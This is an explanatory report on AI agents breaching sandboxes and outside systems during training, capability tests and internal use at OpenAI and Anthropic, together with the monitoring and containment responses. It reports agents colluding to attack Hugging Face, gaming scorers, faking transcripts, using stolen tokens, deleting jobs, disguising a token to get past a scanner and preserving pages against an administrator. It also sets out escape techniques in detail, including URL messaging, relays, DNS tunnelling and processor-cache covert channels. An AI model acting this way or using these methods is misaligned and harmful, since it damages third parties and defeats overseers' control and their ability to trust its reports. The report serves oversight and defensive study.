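A web request consists of a method, an address, some headers and sometimes a body. Browsers use the GET method to read a page and usually use POST to send something, such as a completed form. The simplest read-only rule would allow GET requests and block everything else.

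This rule would block some harmless reading. Git LFS, a system for handling large files, starts a download with a POST request, so an agent couldn't use it to fetch a dataset. The rule would also let some writing through, because some sites make changes in response to a GET request, such as cancelling a subscription when someone opens a link.

A web request that changes nothing on the site can still carry a message, because the sender writes the address. OpenAI gives a hypothetical example based on what it saw in training. An agent puts its answer to question 12 in a web address and asks there for the answer to question 19. A shared index page stores the address, where other agents find it. A filter that checks only the HTTP method can't distinguish this from an ordinary page visit.

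Another problem is that an agent may find passwords or login tokens online. A token is usually sent in the request's headers, and the website treats the request as coming from the token's owner, so the agent can read private material with a plain GET request. A gateway could remove every token that the developer didn't issue, but it would have to recognise tokens wherever an agent might put them, including in the address.

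An agent can also act through other websites. During the July 2026 tests, agents at OpenAI packed a web page, including a small program, into one very long address and passed it to a public screenshot service. The service's browser opened the page and ran the program, which requested information from other services and displayed the replies. The agents read the replies from the screenshot.

A stricter gateway could allow only addresses that appeared in earlier search results or pages, so the model couldn't compose its own. This would prevent most of these tricks but also stop the model from using a site's search box. And if another agent could write to one of the permitted pages, it could leave a prepared address there.

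### OpenAI's web service in May 2026

In the training experiment where an agent left a note asking for a protein database file, agents had internet access through WebCache. On 13 May, another agent in the experiment needed the same file. It searched the web for the file's name, a code calculated from its contents, and the protein sequence, and it also searched source code. When these searches failed, the agent tried Hugging Face because it thought the exercise might have come from there. It then used a Hugging Face user's login token, which was already exposed online, to try to find the file.

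OpenAI identifies this as a training run, so a model in training used a stranger's login on a live website. OpenAI doesn't report that the agent changed anything in the account. The experiment was supposed to have web access, so no barrier had failed.

On 26 May, agents using WebCache also began to write. They had found six exposed Hugging Face tokens, and OpenAI's timeline follows them for 78 minutes (times are in UTC):

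| Time | Action |
|---|---|
| 19:50 | Agents request the same file from two Hugging Face datasets, one of them published by OpenAI |
| 20:04 | They write a file to a repository associated with a user's account, the earliest confirmed file written to an external platform |
| 20:15 | They request the creation of a private dataset, using the same token |
| 20:49 | They install a small relay program on Hugging Face's service for hosting apps |
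| 20:54 | They use the relay to run a Google search for the file's identifier |
| 21:07 | They ask for access to two restricted benchmark datasets |
| 21:08 | They use a second account to install another relay, through the first one |

The relay weakened the gateway's control over destinations because the gateway handled a connection to Hugging Face, while Hugging Face's machines sent the Google search. A list of permitted sites doesn't limit where requests can go if one of those sites will run a visitor's program.

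It is unclear whether these agents were in training. OpenAI says they were part of an "unrelated research workload", and it uses "research workloads" for both training and tests. Their requests for benchmark datasets might suggest a test, but the agent of 13 May, which was in training, was also looking for the source of its exercise. The earliest confirmed write to an outside platform therefore can't confidently be counted as a training incident.

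News reports of other incidents can be equally unclear about whether they happened during training. *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet*, an article on the technology site Lowyat.NET, lists an Australian government website among the systems that OpenAI's agents reportedly hacked, but doesn't say whether those agents were in training, being tested or in use.

In another case, agents posted messages on a German wiki, including advice on getting around sandbox restrictions. According to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions*, the wiki's administrator began deleting the pages in alphabetical order, and one agent responded by creating a backup page whose name began with "ZZZ". It is unclear whether these agents were in training at the time.

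The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity linked to its agents. That figure comes from a broad review of the models' activity, so it doesn't measure how often training runs affect outside systems.

### From case-by-case approval to an offline web

Immediately after the July intrusion, OpenAI paused frontier-model runs in its research clusters if they could execute code or use tools with internet access. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company restored a limited way to run code fairly quickly. OpenAI then considered each workload separately, and some could resume only after further changes.

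The rules OpenAI described in August barred high-risk workloads from reaching the internet, either directly or through another service. They could use only a service with cached web content, and only when a specific task needed it. Other research workloads could also have live pages fetched, but only with case-by-case approval.

OpenAI has since ended live internet access for all frontier models during training. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October 2026, calls the replacement an "offline world". The company saved and indexed a large number of real web pages, so that a model can practise searching and browsing without contacting the sites. Models still have browsers, computer-use tools and places to run code, and they may communicate only with agents approved for the same work. All of OpenAI's frontier RL now works this way, according to *OpenAI造了个“假互联网”，两个被隔离的AI竟靠CPU缓存暗中传话*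 (2026), an article on the Chinese technology news site Huxiu.

The offline web of stored pages was already in place on 20 September, when an agent sent questions to an outside chatbot, and it did not prevent the incident. OpenAI's statement, which ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) reproduces, describes the agent as finding a way out of the offline world. Some news reports instead present the offline web as a response to the incident.

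### How an address lookup can carry a question

The September agent got past the web filter through DNS, the system a computer normally uses to translate a website's name into a numerical address before opening the site. If the local lookup service has no address stored for a name, it sends the query to other servers, and the query can reach a server run by the name's owner.

This lets a lookup carry text. Suppose someone owns the name "example" and an agent looks up "capital-of-france.example". The owner's server receives the words "capital-of-france", and its reply can contain text as well. The agent can therefore send a question and get an answer without opening a web page, so a filter on page requests would not stop this. A developer can prevent it by restricting the lookup service to names the sandbox needs, or by blocking the service from contacting outside servers.

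### The pause and the return to training

OpenAI resumed RL training and internal use of its most capable models on 1 October, 11 days after the incident had led it to pause them. (NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the incident itself to 2 September, but OpenAI's own statement gives 20 September.)

During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents running on its models with the strongest hacking skills attack its research environment. The company had cut many outside connections after July but kept some for metrics, logging and authentication. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the agents found weaknesses in almost all of these services, which gave them limited internet access. In one case Huxiu describes, they reached a blocked login function of the metrics service and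 then had the service open outside addresses for them.

The agents also found a way to communicate between two virtual machines that had no network connection and no shared files they could write to. Both machines ran on the same physical computer and so shared its processor cache, a small, fast memory for recently used data. One agent could push the other's data out of the cache, and the other could detect this because its next reads took longer. Two agents can then pass a message one bit at a time, for example by treating slow reads as 1 and fast reads as 0.

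In most of these cache experiments, OpenAI gave the agents hints about the general approach or how to encode a message. Huxiu reports that some commentators dismissed the result because of the hints, while others thought it right to give the attacker favourable conditions. The hints matter for estimating how likely a model is to discover the method during ordinary training. They matter less for designing a sandbox, because the experiments established that the channel exists, and a later model may need no hints.

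OpenAI repaired the weaknesses it found and added monitoring for attempts to collaborate. It concluded, as quoted in The Tribune, that the attacking agents had found no easy way onto the internet that would also have hidden them from the company's monitors. The agents did reach the live internet during the exercise, so the case for resuming training depended partly on the repairs and partly on monitors detecting an attempt. On 22 October, METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research announced that they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system that the search had missed.

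OpenAI now covers large-scale attacks of this kind in the safety cases it uses to decide whether frontier training and tests can go ahead.

### What training loses without the live web

According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, OpenAI considers the live internet unnecessary for training and most tests. The company plans to keep it off until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but it hasn't explained what those safeguards would have to achieve. UNN's *OpenAI will no longer train its AI models on the open internet*, citing TechCrunch, notes that it is still unknown how well models will learn from the offline web compared with the open internet.

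Besides any security benefit, using stored pages keeps the content the same for every attempt at a task and stops the expected answer from going out of date. If a live page changes between attempts, some of the difference in scores comes from the page instead of the model's behaviour.

The main drawback of stored pages is that no collection is complete. A model can't learn to deal with a site that nobody saved, and missing material can encourage it to look for a way out of its environment, as in the May and September training runs. A developer that switches to stored pages therefore has to check that the collection contains enough to solve each task.

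Simulated services let a model practise the actions that stored pages can't support, such as posting a message or placing an order. Huxiu mentions an earlier example, WebArena, a set of working imitation websites that researchers built to test web agents. The developer can reset an imitation site after each run, and the grader can check the site's database to see whether the model completed the task.

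But an imitation contains only the functions that somebody built, and it may give the model access to things that a real site would not. OpenAI reports a training task in which an agent had to publish a post on an imitation social network with a displayed time of noon on 22 April 2025. The site's interface had no way to set the time. The agent found that its browser ran with full control of the machine, and used this to gain the same control. It then changed the time by interfering with a running program, and earned a reward. On a real social network, the post would have been on a company's server, so the agent could not have changed it just by controlling its own machine.

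Case-by-case approval preserves the most realism, because approved tasks can use real websites, but it is hard to maintain. An unnamed OpenAI security engineer quoted by UNN points out that training runs need many kinds of resources and that thousands of researchers constantly create and modify environments. A task can therefore soon differ from the one that was approved. Approval also applies to a whole workload, whereas the harm comes from individual requests. The training experiment of 13 May had permission to use the web, which did not prevent an agent from using a stranger's token.

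The most drastic alternative is to physically disconnect the data centre. Former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler told Fortune that research teams would then practically have to work inside data centres around the world. He doubts the security benefit would justify this, especially for a company that did it alone.

Anthropic has also begun to restrict internet access for its newest models, according to The New Indian Express's *OpenAI to train AI models without internet access*. These restrictions protect outside websites while a model is still learning by trial and error. They also mean that a model intended to browse for customers may first use the live web in a capability test or when the developer's staff start using it, after most of its behavior has formed.

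## Capability tests before release

Capability tests normally leave a model's weights unchanged, so they don't turn bad behaviour into a habit the way training can. But the Hugging Face intrusion and all four breaches Anthropic has disclosed from its own testing happened during tests of hacking ability, when the model had fewer safeguards than usual and had been told to attack something.

### Why tests carry risks of their own

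Anthropic releases its models with classifiers, programs that read a model's inputs and outputs and block prohibited hacking as it happens. Testers switch these off because a blocked attempt wouldn't show whether the model could have succeeded. OpenAI's tests in July 2026 also ran without the system prompt (standing instructions) that its products use and without the second model that reviews risky tool calls.

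Hacking tests require the model to carry out an attack. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the tester hides a piece of secret data, called the flag, on another machine, and the model has to break in and retrieve it. In ExploitGym, the set of 898 tasks that OpenAI was running in July, the model is given a known flaw in a piece of software and has to produce a working attack that uses it. Looking for weaknesses in nearby systems falls outside most training tasks, but it is the assigned work in a hacking test, and the run becomes harmful only if the model picks the wrong target.

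Testers also run these tasks many thousands of times, and Anthropic points out that hacking tests favour persistence and ingenuity in getting around obstacles. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that models broke into outside organisations in six of the 141,006 runs in its first review, or about one in 23,500.

Although the weights stay fixed, a run can use what earlier runs left behind. On 19 July, agents running a different OpenAI model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in the company's package service. They used these to regain administrator access to the service without repeating the earlier agents' work.

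### The Hugging Face intrusion

From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym tasks, in separate sandboxes that should have kept them from contacting one another. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt later read the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts, with heavy help from AI models. They published their findings as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

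On the evening of 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible left a request for ideas in the package service. Other agents using the service found it and replied. Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

The agents soon divided up the work. One agent with a large remaining budget sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Others ran experiments that could ruin their own chances but would help the rest. For example, some left behind a small program that, after they had stopped running, reported to the board when OpenAI's scoring software checked their answer. METR concludes that the group reached milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. The test was supposed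 to measure what a single agent can do, and a result obtained this way gives little evidence of that.

On 9 July, agents took over an application that a customer was running on the cloud service Modal, without breaching Modal's own platform. This gave them freer internet access than the package service did. The next day, an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' login tokens in a public dataset and posted them on the board. Early on 11 July, the agent used a specially prepared dataset to make a Hugging Face server disclose internal information, including the company's own credentials.

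Hundreds of agents then dropped other projects and joined in. That afternoon, one of them ran its own commands on a Hugging Face server. Less than 13 hours later, the group had administrator-level access across several of the company's computing clusters. About 700 agents took part. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined. About 95% of the agents involved ran an internal research model, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol.

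By OpenAI's count, the agents ran code on 41 of the production workers that process datasets for Hugging Face and downloaded four private code repositories. They obtained credentials for the company's private network and its messaging platform. They also copied private data, including a 731 MB file from a user's account. They altered a private repository, but the change never reached live software.

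The attack slowed before Hugging Face shut it out. At around 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, for reasons METR could not determine. All 11 agents that METR's analysis ranked as the main coordinators had gone by early that morning. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

### Impossible tasks and long runs

OpenAI traces the incident partly to tasks the agents could not complete. Across many attempts, no model had produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the tasks in the test but 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

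Whether a model has solved a task doesn't reliably show whether the task can be solved as intended. METR reports that ExploitGym's creators think 30–40% of the target programs can't be broken into using the flaw that the model has to use, which is more than the 22% that no model had solved. Some agents may have passed by another route, since OpenAI's scorer checked whether the flag was correct but not how the agent had obtained it.

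Run length also mattered. To measure its models' maximum capabilities, OpenAI let some agents reason for far longer than its products allow. Agents with a higher reasoning setting were more likely to take part in the message board. The effects of task difficulty and running time are hard to separate, because an agent with an impossible task has no solution to submit and so keeps looking around.

OpenAI had trained the research model for persistence and for working with other agents. Its report attributes the July attack to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, persistent models and messages that drew other agents away from their work. But all of these had already appeared together on a smaller scale in its training runs in May, when agents that lacked a file asked one another for it through the package service.

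The agents' instructions told them to use only the specified flaw, and one agent wrote in its reasoning that "the user only authorizes target server, not HF infra", so they can't be excused as having misunderstood the limits of the exercise. METR found one agent that called the activity malicious and did not take part. Another decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines but kept using the stolen credentials. Such hesitation very rarely changed what the agents did.

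### What the agents were looking for

OpenAI says the agents attacked Hugging Face because they were trying to cheat by finding the solutions online. METR thinks they did it mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

In METR's version, the agents needed only hours after setting up the board to work out how ExploitGym generates its flags, which let them produce the correct flag for any task. But they had read the research paper that introduced ExploitGym, and wrongly expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained in an unintended way. OpenAI had not switched on any such check, so the agents could have received full marks by submitting the flags. Instead, they spent days trying to deceive the check they expected.

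To test this reading, METR had AI models classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour of recruitment. An agent could have several motives:

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
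| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| A way to reset the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When the models had to choose one main motive for each agent, they chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. METR did not check the classifications in detail, and an agent might want other agents' records for either purpose. Still, METR's account fits the circumstances better, because many of the agents already had the flags and were confident that their task had no legitimate solution.

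This difference affects which remedies would help. Blocking access to published solutions would do little to stop agents that are trying to understand the scorer. Telling agents truthfully how the test works and removing impossible tasks would address more of what METR found.

The agents also tried to falsify their transcripts because they expected the scorer to read them. Some found a way to make a transcript show one command while a different one ran. METR found faked tool calls in at least 96 transcripts, roughly 7% of those it examined. All the fakes it noticed were small trials, and the reasoning it saw was about fooling the automated scorer, not people. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors ultimately see. OpenAI supplied the transcripts METR examined, so the two findings are hard to reconcile unless the graders and monitors read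 a separate log.

### Anthropic's four incidents

All four of Anthropic's incidents took place in capture-the-flag exercises built by Irregular, an outside company whose test environments had internet access by mistake. According to its prompts, Claude had no internet access.

In one exercise, the fictional target company had the same name as a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs, took credentials and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of production data. It recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise.

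Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public package registry for the programming language Python. It needed an email address to register, and thought it needed a phone number to get one. It tried and failed to find money for a phone number, and eventually found a free email provider that PyPI had not blocked. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company that scans new packages for malware, and Claude used credentials from that system to enter the company's database.

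An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's web application. It stopped when it identified the target as real.

In the fourth incident, in January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Anthropic missed this case in its first search and disclosed it on 9 September. Anthropic found it while collecting transcripts for METR. It then scanned a much larger set of 481 million transcripts, including records of RL environments, and found no other case as serious.

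### A revised explanation

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. Claude had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, and Anthropic took this to be what Claude believed. Anthropic withdrew that conclusion in its September assessment and now attributes the behaviour to recklessness in pursuit of a task and to biased reasoning, in which the model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue.

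The main evidence comes from resampling, in which researchers rerun the model from a chosen point in the transcript, change the information it sees, and check whether it acts differently. When they made it clearer to Mythos 5 that it was not in a simulation, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but carried on in much the same way. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the results of individual tool calls without the earlier context. These copies were much more likely than the model in the incident to conclude that the system was real.

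Resampling also weakened Anthropic's encouraging observation from July that its most recent model stopped by itself once it recognised a real target. In most reruns, the model continued the attack, so its decision to stop may have been luck. Opus 4.7, however, became significantly less likely to proceed when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

Anthropic then built simulated versions of the incidents to test other models. In one exercise, which could only be solved by going outside the permitted scope, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The rate was about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. These models acted harmfully only after stating that the environment was simulated, which was true, so the figures may not carry over to real systems.

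All of this is Anthropic's analysis of its own models. METR has agreed to investigate the four incidents independently, under an agreement that runs for an initial eight weeks. It will have access to further transcripts and to employees, who may share confidential information with it.

### Three ways out of a test

Some testers give a model internet access on purpose. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, did so in 122 runs and recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of them. Anthropic says the incident involved Claude Mythos 5, again without its usual safeguards against hacking.

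AISI's rate of about one run in 12 and the rate of one in 23,500 in Anthropic's first review measure different things. AISI counted unsanctioned actions of any kind in runs that all had internet access. Anthropic counted break-ins at outside organisations, in a large collection of runs in which the model might have had internet access.

The table sorts the incidents by how the model reached outside systems.

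| Way out | Tests | Effects outside |
|---|---|---|
| A connection left open by mistake | Anthropic's exercises at Irregular | Break-ins at several organisations, and a malicious package that ran on 15 systems |
| Access that the testers allowed | AISI's runs with internet access | 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs |
| A barrier that agents broke through | OpenAI's ExploitGym runs | An attack on Hugging Face by about 700 agents, and misuse of accounts and an application on other services |

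Meta and Google have also had incidents in tests at Irregular. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that a Meta model hacked a real company during a safety test, and repeats the outlet's earlier summary of the summer, "three breaches, three labs, one vendor". The shared contractor makes an open connection the most likely explanation for these cases too, but doesn't prove it.

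The Next Web attributes Anthropic's four incidents to a problem in the supply chain for tests rather than to independent failures of the models. That explains how the models got onto the internet, but not why Mythos 5 kept going despite so many signs that its surroundings were real, or why Opus 4.7 attacked a company it knew was real. Fixing the connection would have prevented the harm in these tests but left the models just as willing to act the same way elsewhere.

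### Anthropic's rules for outside testers

In August 2026, Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards against hacking to commit to a set of rules that Anthropic also follows.

By default, the test must run in a hardened sandbox with no internet access. The sandbox may connect only to the service that runs the model, and the tester keeps that service's access keys outside the sandbox. The tester checks these settings before every test. This rule covers the fault behind Anthropic's own incidents and would also exclude a shared package service like the one at OpenAI.

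Before testing begins, the model must examine the sandbox for weaknesses and then try to escape, under close human supervision and without internet access. It is instructed to stop and report if it succeeds. Anthropic recommends running this check inside a second sandbox.

Testers also have to confirm that every task is solvable in principle, which may be the hardest rule to follow. METR notes that it isn't always easy to tell whether an attacker can exploit a given flaw. Testers could keep only the tasks that somebody has already solved, but they might then lose the difficult tasks that best distinguish the strongest models.

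The prompt must state which targets and actions are in scope, and phrase the limits as instructions. If somebody has left a connection open, "You should not access the internet" is still a valid instruction, whereas "You do not have internet access" is false and gives the model a reason to think the real sites it finds are simulated. The resampling results for Opus 4.7 suggest that clear limits can help, but the agents in the Hugging Face attack knew they were out of scope and continued anyway.

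A monitor that has been given the scope of the exercise must follow the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic during the run. If the model goes out of scope, the monitor alerts a person and ends the exercise. Before a test that needs internet access, Anthropic and the tester work out whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes out of scope.

At the end of August, the outside tester METR (2026) reported that an initial scan of its own tests had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties.

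### Whether such tests predict ordinary use

These incidents happened under unusual conditions, so they may be weak evidence of how the same models behave for customers. Few customers ask for a cyberattack, switch off the safeguards or let an agent work for days on an impossible task. Anthropic considers the behaviour in its incidents unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs Claude to attack anything.

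OpenAI has some experimental support for this view. After the intrusion, it built a test that measures how often a model tries to compromise systems outside its task while working on ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with the harness and system prompt from OpenAI's products instead of the simpler prompts used to test research models. OpenAI attributes the result to the ChatGPT harness in one passage of its report and to the Codex harness in another. The task was still to develop an attack, so the reduction came from the change in setup.

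The result is encouraging, but the remaining risk depends on the starting rate. If a model crossed the line in 5% of test runs, a 100-fold reduction would leave one run in 2,000, or about 500 attempts in a million similar runs. Ordinary requests should lead to attempts less often, but products handle far more requests than any test does.

The finding also suggests that the model's restraint depends heavily on its instructions and the software around it. The same weights can behave very differently once somebody removes those instructions and software for a test or for research. A model can also get past a barrier without being given a hacking task, as the unauthorised GitHub submission by an OpenAI model showed.

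The figure is least informative about models that never become products. OpenAI did not intend to release the research model that led the attack on Hugging Face, but a small number of OpenAI staff were using it for internal research.

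## Use of new models inside the company

Much of the work that staff do with a new model affects real systems. An agent may use valid credentials to edit the company's code, start jobs on its computing clusters and read its data. Because the work requires this access, the developer can't prevent harm just by isolating the agent and has to distinguish the changes it wants from those it doesn't.

Companies often use new models in their own AI research before releasing them, according to *When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Anthropic's staff made heavy use of an exploratory model, Model 2, that the company did not intend to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* quotes a score of 62.8% for Model 2 on a test of how well models can stand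 in for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. The most useful model for a developer's own research may therefore be one that outsiders can't examine.

### What internal agents can reach

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) examines whether Claude Mythos Preview could do serious harm by acting against its developer's intentions. Staff used the model in research, model training, security and the safeguards for released products. Some worked closely with it, while others left it to work alone on tasks lasting hours or a day. It occasionally had relatively sensitive access, but it had no permission to manage access controls, the settings that determine who may use which system. Despite this limit, Anthropic concluded that the model had the opportunity to take most of the harmful actions the company was worried about.

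Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) reports that a year earlier, the company's engineers would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service. By May 2026 such access was routine. The report divides the risk into the likelihood of a failure and the damage a failure could do. Better training and safeguards have reduced the likelihood, but the possible damage grows as agents become more capable.

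### A coding task from request to merged change

Suppose an engineer asks an agent to speed up the program that feeds data into training runs. The agent reads the existing code, edits its own copy and tests it on a cluster. It then opens a pull request, a proposal to add the edited code to the shared codebase. If the reviewers approve, someone merges the change, and later training runs use it. The table shows where this task could do harm and which of Anthropic's measures apply.

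| Step | What could go wrong | What limits the harm |
|---|---|---|
| The agent receives the request and any standing instructions | An outdated instruction gives it more freedom than the engineer intended | The agent can't manage access controls |
| It searches code, documents and messages | It finds a login token and uses it without permission | A sandbox, or a program that can block risky actions |
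| It runs test jobs on a shared cluster | It deletes other people's jobs | The same measures, and later review of the record |
| It opens a pull request | The new code contains a mistake or a hidden weakness | A human reviewer, a Claude reviewer and automatic tests |
| Someone merges the change | The weakness affects every training run that uses the code | People or models who read the code later, and can reverse the change |

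At Anthropic, people review most of the important code for infrastructure and model development, but only some research code, before it enters the shared codebases. In April, Claude Opus 4.6 also checked proposed changes for common errors, obvious security flaws and differences between their intended and actual effects. Where appropriate, automatic tests check that security rules still hold, for example that two machines which should not exchange traffic still can't.

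Code review comes late in the task, after the agent may have spent hours running commands on real systems. Internal agents have misbehaved before reaching review. NDTV quotes Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6, which describes "aggressive acquisition of authentication tokens" during internal pilot use. Mythos Preview twice deleted large numbers of cluster jobs by accident, which code review would not have prevented.

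People may also lack the time for review. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company is handing more of its AI development to its own models. By Anthropic's count, Claude now writes about 80% of the company's code, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has become the bottleneck. If the number of reviewers doesn't keep up, each change will get less attention or wait longer.

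### The scale of internal use

The most detailed figures are self-reported ones that Anthropic published in September 2026. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on the company's main internal platform at any one time in August.

Anthropic also estimates how much of its AI research and development its agents lead. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that Claude "leads" a task if it can complete most of the work from a general request while a person supervises. By this measure, Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic based the estimate on internal records such as Slack messages, and reports that no area it measured was fully autonomous.

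### OpenAI's long-running model

In July 2026 OpenAI described what had happened when a small number of staff used a model designed to work alone for very long periods. The model had already disproved a geometry conjecture by Paul Erdős. It also made the unauthorised GitHub submission to a public benchmark.

Claude Opus 4.7, another developer's model, soon found that submission while the company Prime Intellect was testing the model on the same benchmark. Opus used the submission's method in its own record-setting entry and credited the submission.

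In another case, the model was working on a problem to which other systems had submitted successful but private solutions. It tried to recover these from the evaluation system, but a scanner detected a login token in its command and blocked it. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces and had the program join them as it ran, so the scanner could not detect it. The model said in both its reasoning and its comments to the user that it was getting around the scanner. Anyone reading these as it worked could have noticed the problem, but the scanner checked only for tokens.

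OpenAI's earlier tests missed such behaviour partly because the company had designed them for models that work for shorter periods. Earlier models gave up when they met a barrier, but this one kept trying. If, for example, each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, a model that stopped after five attempts would succeed about 5% of the time, and one that made 100 attempts would succeed about 63% of the time, even if it were no better at hacking. OpenAI also found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long runs.

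Many of the existing safeguards had a similar limitation because they checked one action at a time. Each step in a long run can look acceptable even when the whole sequence leads to something nobody would have approved.

OpenAI paused internal use of the model. Before restoring limited access, it built new tests from the failures it had seen and trained the model to keep following its instructions over long runs. It also added a monitor that tracks the whole run and can pause it and alert the user, who can resume it if the alarm was false. OpenAI also made long sessions easier for users to inspect.

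To check the new safeguards, OpenAI reran a small set of internal tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the missed actions to be low in severity. OpenAI gave no catch rate, and the model did not always repeat its earlier behaviour, so the test is weak evidence of how much the safeguards would catch in general.

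In one of the missed cases, the model noticed that a resource had disappeared and, without good reason, logged in to other machines assigned to its user. It also tried to get into other employees' machines, but failed. In another, it issued a command to stop every process it was allowed to stop on its machine, but the command timed out before it took effect. The severity of these cases was low partly because of failed attempts and luck.

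OpenAI reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks after it restored access. It published this on 20 July, the day it discovered that its agents had attacked Hugging Face during capability tests. The two findings are compatible, but they show that a good record in one setting is weak evidence about another. The settings can also be hard to separate. OpenAI presents the GitHub submission as a lesson from internal use, but the model made the submission while staff were evaluating it on a benchmark.

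### What monitoring of internal agents has found

Anthropic screens every action on its main internal platform before it runs. In August the monitor assessed more than a billion agent decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, according to Mint. That is at least 21,000 blocked actions, or roughly 700 a day. Anthropic's figures don't show how many of these would have done harm, or how many harmful actions got through.

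This screening appears to be much broader than in April, when Anthropic used either a sandbox or a blocking program for the most autonomous internal uses. Anthropic had not tested either measure against the serious risks it was considering, and thought Mythos Preview could probably get past at least one of them. The model had already bypassed earlier versions of these measures to do harmless things.

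A separate system reviews agents' work afterwards. In April it covered most agent use, but unevenly. For the most common harnesses, a monitor that could see both the prompts and the model's output checked a quarter of the exchanges in which the agent took an action. For other internal traffic involving tools, it checked only 0.2%. The monitors flagged about 1% of the traffic they checked, and after further automatic filtering, researchers read about 50 runs a week.

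This review found several of the most dangerous actions Mythos Preview had taken inside the company, and some cases of dishonesty that nobody had noticed. As far as the system could tell, fewer than one output in 500,000 showed the model lying about such actions or trying to make them harder to notice. But the review didn't bring the two mass deletions to anyone's attention, even though the first stage had flagged both. Anthropic thinks the filter probably dropped them because it prioritized more catastrophic kinds of risk.

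By September the system was flagging about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and people received about 50 of them, or one in 2,000. People received about as many in April, when Claude was leading far less of the company's research. Human review does not seem to have grown with the agents' workload, though the two counts may not be strictly comparable.

Some use escaped review altogether. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a rud.is blog post about the report, describes how an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Anthropic was not logging this employee's use of AI, and the automated review didn't cover it. Old instructions led the agent to start further agents with their permission checks switched off, and these agents deleted jobs on the cluster. According to rud.is, the cyber incidents that led Anthropic to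 raise its estimate of the risk from misaligned models all occurred in the kind of traffic that the monitor sampled at 0.2%.

At the end of August, Anthropic announced that it had extended the later review to most other internal use of agents. It was also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards. These controls matter because one employee's settings can remove several protections at once, as happened in the deletion case.

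OpenAI has started publishing regular reports on unexpected or unauthorised behaviour by its models. It released the first six in September, according to The Business Times.

### Whether staff make internal use safer

Some people think internal use is the first stage with serious stakes, because the model can affect the developer's research and future models. In Anthropic's analysis, a misaligned model might alter the results of safety research, hide weaknesses in code or corrupt the data that trains its successors. It might also copy itself out of the company or keep running inside it without authorisation. The company prioritises versions of this threat that could raise the probability of a global catastrophe by half or more. It rated the overall risk from Mythos Preview as very low in April, and in August raised its general estimate of the risk from misalignment to "low".

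The opposing view is that staff make internal use safer than training, where nobody watches most runs. Anthropic's employees know the mistakes Mythos Preview tends to make, such as writing insecure code or overstating research results, and they usually check its work. If a harmful plan spread among hundreds of agents over several days, an employee or researcher would probably come across it. Staff also investigate incidents partly in person, so an agent would find it hard to stop an investigation by interfering with the company's messages.

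How much this helps depends on how closely people are involved. Anthropic considers serious harm very unlikely if people review and revise everything a model does, but more likely if models routinely do important technical work with little oversight. Its figures show a shift towards the second arrangement. A person who assigns a task and reads the result hours later can't stop a bad command in between, and OpenAI's model spent an hour looking for a way out of its sandbox.

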